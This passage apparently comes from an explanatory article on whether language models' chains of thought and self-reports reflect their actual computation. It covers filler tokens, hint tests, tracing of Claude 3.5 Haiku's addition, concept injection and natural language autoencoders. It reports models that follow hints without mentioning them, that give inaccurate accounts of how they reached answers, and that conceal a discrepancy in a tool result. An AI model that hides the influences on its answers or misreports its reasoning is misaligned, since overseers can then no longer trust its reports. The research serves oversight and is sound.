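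The restriction to parallel tasks follows from the architecture. When the model writes an intermediate result such as "21", that result goes back in at the first layer, but a filler dot carries no result because it is the same whatever the model has computed. Filler therefore gives the model more positions to compute at, but doesn't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on each other.

Newer models no longer need the special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, use the term "invisible reasoning" for computation in the hidden states that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the output. They asked 13 models to answer immediately, either directly after the question or after a list counting from 1 to 100. The prompt contained ten worked examples in the same format. The table shows accuracy without and with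 the counting for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | Multiplication of four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% / 57.0% | 71.8% / 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% / 40.2% | 61.0% / 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% / 61.7% | 96.0% / 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% / 32.7% | 70.6% / 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% / 14.1% | 77.0% / 82.7% |
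| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% / 9.7% | 69.6% / 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but this figure is doubtful. Researchers can't insert text into its replies through its interface, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which answers they could count. The error margin they report fits a sample of about 80 problems, compared with 1,000 for most other results. On multiplication, where the margin fits the full sample, Opus 4.6 gained 7.1 points.

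Whether filler helps also depends on the kind of filler and on the prompt. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B, but other sequences did. Digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. A null result with one filler and one prompt, like the one from 2023, is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use any filler.

It is less clear what the models do with the additional positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 only when the filler came after the question, which suggests that the models use those positions to work on it. On a two-step task about the position of letters, filler after the question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70%.

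But Baherwani and colleagues found a case where this explanation fails. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, Qwen3-235B still did better on multiplication with filler than without it, provided the prompt had no worked examples. The filler positions had no access to the two numbers, so they can't have helped multiply them. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributes its attention.

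Gains from filler complicate the test of dependence, because some of the benefit of ordinary reasoning may also come from the additional token positions. If a model scores 50% without reasoning, 60% with filler of the same length and 90% with its own reasoning, filler alone produces a quarter of the 40-point gain. In Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, filler helped much less than real reasoning.

### Swapping in the reasoning for another question

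Filler differs from ordinary reasoning in style as well as content. A swap avoids the difference in style by using real reasoning from a different problem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used swaps on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They had trained one version of each model to imitate written solutions to school mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

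For each of 128 problems, they recorded the model's reasoning z and answer y. They then replaced z with reasoning from five other problems, choosing texts of similar length, and measured

drop = p(y | x, z) − p(y | x, z_other)

where x is the original question. If the model needed only the additional positions, the drop should be close to zero. It was between 0.84 and 0.92 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between about 0.59 and 0.69 for the version of Llama 3.2 1B trained by reinforcement learning. The drops were statistically significant in every run, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that none of the models was reasoning invisibly.

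That conclusion is too strong. The result shows that the models read the text, but they could also be computing something in their hidden states that the wrong text overrides. In the printed examples, the last sentence of the reasoning states the answer, so a model that only copied the last number would show a large drop too. Removing the final sentence from both texts before the swap would be a fairer test.

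The size of the drop also matters more than its statistical significance. In one run of Gemma 3 1B, the drop was only 0.05. This version was among the Gemma versions that imitated written solutions, and the same group was the exception to the general pattern in Sullivan and Koller's truncation test. Together, the two tests suggest that this model made little use of its text.

Even when a model relies on its written steps, they can explain its calculation poorly. In one problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that the dog cost $100, subtracted $30 from "the cost of the dog", and gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another problem it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The numbers lead to the right answer, but a reader who took the words literally would misunderstand the calculation.

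Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow written reasoning by having three small language models predict the answer from part of it, without seeing the question. The small models did worse with reasoning from Llama and Gemma when those models had been trained by reinforcement learning rather than by imitation. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer whatever the reasoning says, so the reasoning can become harder for others to follow without becoming less useful to the model that writes it.

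### Which sentences matter

A current reasoning model's chain of thought can be more than a hundred sentences long, and the answer may not depend on all of them equally. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the most influential sentences. It used a 14-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and ten mathematics problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts. It examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

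Their main method is resampling. To measure the influence of a sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, where the model may write something else instead. If the new sentence means nearly the same as the old one, the comparison is uninformative, so they keep only continuations that begin with a clearly different sentence. Influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers:

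influence = Σ p_without(a) × ln [p_without(a) / p_with(a)]

where the sum runs over all the answers a. Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases with the sentence and 40% with a different one, and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The influence is 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38.

When measured by resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. Forced answering instead showed the largest changes at the calculations. The results differ because forced answering stops the model before it can carry out a plan, while resampling lets it continue.

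In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110), so the correct answer is 19. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at this sentence, but forced answering did not detect the rise. Much later, after converting the number to 419,430 and getting 19, the model found why its two results differed.

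A sentence can get a low score even when the solution requires its result. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will calculate 419,430 in nearly every continuation. If it reaches that number by a different route, the answer stays the same, so the original calculation gets a low score. Bogdan and colleagues mention such cases as a limit of their analysis. They also chose only problems where the model was unsure of the answer, which makes influential sentences more likely.

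They checked the links between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed weakly with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions. The average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### Does the text mention the hint?

Even a complete map of how the sentences depend on each other can miss a cause that lies outside the text. Researchers test for this by adding a hint towards a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and comparing the answers given with and without it. If the answer changes to D, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

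Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023. They gave models worked examples that favoured one answer option. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their choice in their written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

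These percentages leave out the questions where the hint had no effect. If a hint changes 40 of 200 answers to the suggested option and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 10 / 40 = 25%. A model that rarely follows hints could have the same rate, based on far fewer cases.

Some answers also change by chance. A good control is a sentence of similar length that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "A Stanford professor wrote this question". If this sentence changes 4 answers to option D and the real hint changes 40, about 4 of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint hasn't omitted a cause of the answer.

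The two rates describe models from early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations almost exclusively tested proprietary models or a single open family, usually DeepSeek, and extends the test to a wide range of open models. Testing more families matters because developers train their models' reasoning in different ways.

A disclosure rate also doesn't show how an unmentioned hint affects the answer. The hint might lead the model to write one badly flawed step, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling from different points in the reasoning to distinguish these cases. The chance of the hinted answer should jump at the flawed step if there is one, but rise gradually if the bias is spread across many steps.

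### Used or unused, disclosing or silent

Consider the question about the least dense planet again. Without a hint, the model correctly answers Saturn. When the prompt adds that a professor favours Neptune, it answers Neptune. The researcher keeps the hint in the prompt, replaces the reasoning with dots, and asks for the answer again:

| The model's reasoning | Answer with dots instead | Does the answer depend on the text? | Does the text disclose the hint? |
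|---|---|---|---|
| "The professor says Neptune, so I'll choose that." | Saturn | Yes | Yes |
| "The professor says Neptune, so I'll choose that." | Neptune | No | Yes |
| "Neptune contains a lot of hydrogen, so it must be the lightest for its size." | Saturn | Yes | No |
| "Neptune contains a lot of hydrogen, so it must be the lightest for its size." | Neptune | No | No |

Each text appears twice, so a reader can't tell from the words whether the model used them. Correcting the argument about hydrogen may get the model to answer Saturn if its answer depends on that argument, but may change nothing if the answer comes directly from the hint.

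A model might mention the professor but choose Neptune for another reason, so mentioning a hint doesn't guarantee that the hint caused the answer. To check, the researcher has to remove the hint and see whether the answer returns to Saturn.

### The dispute over silent explanations

Researchers disagree about what hint experiments measure when the reasoning never mentions the hint but still affects the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, using hints from a professor, in the prompt's metadata, or as black squares marking an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the reasoning texts didn't mention it.

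They then applied other tests to these silent texts. Replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many conditions, and in up to 60% for one model. Another method trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its immediate answer changes. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the immediate answer when unlearned.

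The test with dots shows whether the answer depends on the text, while unlearning shows whether the text expresses something that the model's weights rely on, even when the model answers without writing. Unlearning counts a whole text as faithful if any one step passes, so a longer text has more chances to pass. Passing either test does not show that the text disclosed the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also let each model answer the same question many times. They calculated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint:

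faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of texts that adopted the hinted answer, c the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k texts from n. For the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 texts, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For the other two kinds of hint, the small models' curves were nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that many omissions are due to compression, because mentions that occurred at random should increase similarly for all hints.

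But different base rates would produce the same contrast. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. If the chance per text is 0.1%, the result is only 0.016, which would look flat on a graph. A score of 0.9 is therefore possible even when 87% of individual texts leave out the hint, and a user normally sees only one text.

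Their causal analysis is more informative. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer for question x followed by reasoning c, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning written in response to it:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the answer "Neptune" a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. Adding a hint to the question but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Combining the original question with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10% to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Most of the hint's influence therefore passes through the written reasoning.

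For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in the metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. In the larger reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so the reasoning written after the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

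These results refute the idea that silent reasoning is always an afterthought. They don't show that it explains the answer well, because an argument for Neptune will make the model more likely to answer "Neptune", whatever prompted the argument. Zaman and Srivastava consider the hint test useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence, but object to using it to measure faithfulness in general. Even if every written step contributed to the answer, someone who wants to know whether the professor influenced it still needs the model to report it.

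The tests also depend on another language model to judge whether a text mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can be high despite such errors when most texts contain no mention. The false mentions also nearly offset the missed ones. For every 100 real mentions, the judge flags about 86 (31 / 0.36), so the overall rate may be roughly right. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words.

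The hint may still be decodable when the text omits it. Using the logit lens, Zaman and Srivastava found words such as "Stanford" or "professor" among the top five predictions at some layers, often near the word "answer", after "however" or at the start of a numbered step. They searched every layer and selected these positions because such words appeared there, so some matches may be due to chance. Counting how often "Harvard" or "lawyer" reaches the top five in the same texts would show how many.

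## Checking a model's own account of how it reached an answer

Hint experiments check whether a model's text names one cause that researchers planted. A model that explains how it got an answer usually claims more than that, because it describes several steps in a particular order. Checking such an account takes four steps:

1. Establish how the network does the task without asking it, using patching or a similar intervention.
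2. Ask the model how it did the task.
3. Compare its account with the mechanism one step at a time, including the order.
4. Change the mechanism, ask again, and see whether the account changes to match.

The fourth step is necessary because an account can be correct by coincidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. The description is accurate, but the model may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting anything. The paper therefore requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning the reported state must cause the report. The model must also have registered the fact about its state before or while reporting it, so an impulse to say "love" that simply produces the word "love" doesn't count.

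Explanations that a model gives after answering often fail the third step. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) told four models that an expert favoured a wrong option, which made them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked in a separate turn to explain their answers, three of the models attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

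The best-known comparison of a model's account with its mechanism comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which used transcoder features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" and found two paths. One estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

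The team then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The team also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the different prompt hadn't made it switch to carrying.

| Step in the model's account | What the tracing showed |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A table entry that gives only the last digit, 5 |
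| Carry the 1 | Nothing that corresponds to it |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate of the whole sum, near 92 |
| The ones come before the tens | Two parallel paths that meet at the end |

The account is partly right about the last digit but wrong about the order. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through adjustments to its weights that nobody describes to it, so its explanation need not match its method. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a similar gap in another setting, where models learned to make decisions long before they could report faithfully on them, and the ability to report then appeared abruptly.

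The tracing runs on a substitute for the original network, so the original could contain a carrying step that the transcoder features miss. The team says the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A false report or another kind of answer?

The model's account is false as a description of what happened in the network. But the question "how did you get that?" is ambiguous. A teacher who asks it usually wants a method that justifies the answer, and carrying the 1 does justify 95. A researcher could remove the ambiguity by describing several methods, including the two paths, and asking which one the network used.

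The account might also be true at a coarser level of description. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a group of 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This "addition circuit" performs several computations in parallel, which determine the answer only in combination. It is still correct to say that the model adds, but the claim that it carries a 1 is more specific, because it names an intermediate value. If the carried 1 is real at some level, changing the last digits should change it.

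Replacing the table entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 1 + 1 would test this. A network that carries would get a last digit of 2 with nothing to carry, so it should answer 82. A network with two separate paths would combine an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 2, so it should answer 92.

Lindsey and colleagues report a similar intervention on a different prompt, but it can't distinguish the two methods. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal and added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the team replaced the table entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998, which shows that it uses the table entry. But 9 + 9 carries a 1, just as 6 + 9 does, so both methods would give 1998.

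Their addition example stops before the fourth step, in which the researcher changes the mechanism and asks for the account again. The best intervention for that step changes how the model computes the answer without changing the answer itself. The swap to 1 + 1 would be a poor choice because it would also change the visible answer, and the model could adapt its account to the new one.

### Which contents a model can report

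A model's report can depend on one internal representation while its behaviour depends on another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this with short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, the researchers used Jacobian-lens directions to replace "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's hidden states. The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted into the text.

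Across eight passages, the stated language changed on essentially every trial, while the continuations were largely unaffected. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, so its presence alone would not have revealed which tasks used it. The team calls a task automatic if it doesn't depend on these directions.

Some information appears in the lens only when a question requires it. In an experiment with eleven passages of fixed line width, Claude had to track the number of characters to break its lines in the right place. While it was only continuing one of these passages, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties left the line break unchanged. When the team asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and Claude answered 46. The same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the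 first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

The count of 46 describes the text well, but the model may have produced it in response to the question. Asking the question before the task can change how the model does the task. Asking it afterwards can't alter the earlier hidden states, but the model may then work out a plausible account from the text instead of reading those states.

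The researchers also asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They split each item's direction into a lens part and a remainder, as they had for the intermediate values in two-step questions. The lens part contained 6–7% of the variance, but swapping in another item's lens part brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to contribute little to its reports.

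### Reporting a change that researchers made

Researchers can create an internal state that the text doesn't reveal and ask the model about it. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. Without any intervention, the model's most likely choice was "elephant". When they added the direction for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, the model named lightning instead, and only at the point in the reply where it had to name the thought. The model named the injected concept correctly in most trials. Because the reply already claimed a detection, the experiment tests whether the model can name an injected concept, but not whether it would notice one.

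Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, tested whether a model could both detect and locate a change to its hidden state. They showed the model ten labelled words and either added a concept's direction to the hidden state at one of them or made no change. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

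| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer of "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Random directions of the same size scored below that, so the models weren't just responding to the strength of the disturbance. But the team used the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test, and the best layer and strength for each model, so typical concepts would score lower.

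A group of attention heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When Zou and colleagues made these later heads attend to a different word, that word's label became the most common answer in all three models, although the injection had not moved. The later heads therefore affect which position the model reports, even when that position is wrong.

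In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered hidden states, attention heads or SAE features in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing (AUROC 0.5007). A linear probe on the same hidden states detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was available. A model trained specifically to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs, even though the alterations used directions it hadn't seen in training.

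The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zou and colleagues selected conditions in which reports succeed, and made the model choose among specific positions. Ferrara tested a wider range of alterations and asked yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer the same way every time. Qwen2.5-7B did so, but its stated confidence differed between altered and unaltered runs (AUROC 0.647). Yes-or-no questions can also produce false successes. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes to anything.

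### Why the order of steps is harder to report

A report of what a model's hidden states contained is less informative than one that also gives the order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model might correctly report that its hidden states contained 21, 42 and 49, but this fits all six orders in which the three values could have appeared. Even if the model gives the right order, it may have worked it out from the rules of arithmetic rather than from its hidden states.

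The hidden state doesn't obviously record the order either, because it is a sum of the layers' results, and a sum doesn't show which result came first. A later token could in principle recover the order, since its middle layers might find 21 at an earlier position and its later layers might find 42 there. But the model would have to detect this difference and carry it forward to the report, and ordinary training does little to reinforce this.

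Zou and colleagues studied models' reports of where along the text a change occurred. These come closest to reports of time, but each trial contained at most one change, so the models never had to compare two events. Position is also easier to report than depth in the network because attention already selects by position.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't learn to describe their own computations from ordinary text, researchers can train them to do so. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran standard interpretability experiments on a model, then trained a copy of it to predict the results in words. In one task, the copy had to predict how patching a given token would change the output. In another, it had to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" would change the model's answer to a multiple-choice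 question. The table shows how often different explainers predicted the complete result for Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training produced a large gain, and the trained copy did better than the other model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can explain it.

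Their third task suggests that an explainer may only need to be similar to the model it explains. The explainers received a feature from Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the texts that activate it. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a version tuned to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Closely related models represent features in similar ways, so they can interpret one another's features. Training also changes the copy but not the model under study, so the trained copy describes the model it was before training.

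Researchers have also trained models to report how they weigh the factors in a choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment in which training on accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.54 to 0.74 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.75 in another. But these weights are stable traits that show up over many choices, so a model could learn to report them without access to any single forward pass.

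Neither kind of training covers the order in which a model computes things. Li and colleagues divided each model's layers into four blocks and asked about one block at a time. Asking about the same value in all four blocks would give a rough account of when the model uses it. The explainer would still learn only what the experiments show, including their errors, so its explanations would omit any parallel path that patching misses.

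### Turning hidden states into text

Natural Language Autoencoders bypass the model's own account by translating its hidden states directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a Claude model together. The verbaliser V receives a hidden state h and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

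‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. The best versions recovered 60–80% of the variance in the hidden states.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true. If the verbaliser writes "King Jungjong" whenever a passage is about the king's Korean dynasty, the reconstructor will learn that the name stands for the dynasty in general, and the reconstruction will be excellent even when the passage never mentions the king. The method makes such errors in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations.

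The two copies could also develop a private code, since the reconstructor only has to decode the verbaliser's descriptions. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text. This rules out a code that depends on the exact wording, but the test wouldn't detect the mistake about the king, because a translation would preserve it.

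A description can have a high reconstruction score and still leave things out, as with SAEs. In the work on Claude's reportable concepts, the part of the hidden state that lens directions could reproduce accounted for at most 10% of the variance. A description could therefore recover 80% of the variance and omit that part entirely.

The descriptions therefore need checks that don't depend on reconstruction:

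| Check | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare claims about the input with the input | Many specific claims were false, and further training did not reduce them | Whether claims about the model's thinking are true |
| Delete one claim and reconstruct again | Deleting true claims did more damage on average | Individual claims, because the results were noisy |
| Look for the same claim at neighbouring tokens | Repeated claims were more often true | Errors that recur |
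| Edit the text and steer with the difference | The output often changed as intended | Whether the original description was complete |

For the last check, the team returned to the couplet about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description at the line break, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden state. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Steering of this kind can simply promote the inserted word, so another experiment, in which the edit named a reason for the choice rather than the choice itself, is more convincing. With a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common than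 steering with a random direction did.

A series of such descriptions can suggest the order of a model's computations across the text. For example, the team asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before it called the tool and later relied on that result. Tracing with SAE features supported this, since features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

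The order here comes from reading separate positions and lining up the results. Each autoencoder covers only one layer, so it can't show a sequence within a forward pass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method currently can't reveal how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. For 36 + 59, it might show a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5, but not that the model computed them in parallel. Anthropic developed the method and has also done the evaluations so far.

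### A test for reports of order

A limited search found no study in which researchers asked a model for the order of its internal steps and checked the reply against a measured order. Such a test needs two intermediate values that don't depend on each other, so that the model can't deduce the order from the task. For example, the prompt could be "What is 4 + 17 plus the number of legs on the animal that spins webs?" The model needs both 21 and "spider" to reach 29, but it could find either one first.

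1. Swap each value in narrow bands of layers to find the depth at which it begins to affect the answer. Keep prompts in which one value clearly comes first, and vary which one the text mentions first.
2. Run each prompt once normally and once with the order reversed. To reverse it, suppress the earlier value at every position until the other has formed, then restore it. Keep only cases in which the answer is still 29.
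3. Have the model answer without writing any reasoning. Then ask whether it had the sum or the animal first, and score only the first word of the reply. Repeat the question with the options exchanged.
4. As controls, suppress and restore an unrelated direction, and weaken one of the two values without changing the order. Otherwise the model might simply name whichever value is stronger.

Both runs of a prompt contain the same text and the same answer, so a model that relies on these alone will give the same value both times and be right only once. Suppose there are 200 such prompts, and the model's reply changes correctly in 70, changes the wrong way in 10 and stays the same in 120. The model is then right in 2 × 70 + 120 = 260 of 400 runs, or 65%. The important comparison is between 70 and 10, because the 120 unchanged replies provide no evidence about whether the model has access to the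 order.

A score near 50% could mean that the hidden states at the question contain no trace of the order, or that the model fails to put it into words. Training a probe to tell the two runs apart and testing it on new prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe succeeds, the next step is to train the model to report the order on some of the prompts and test it on the rest.
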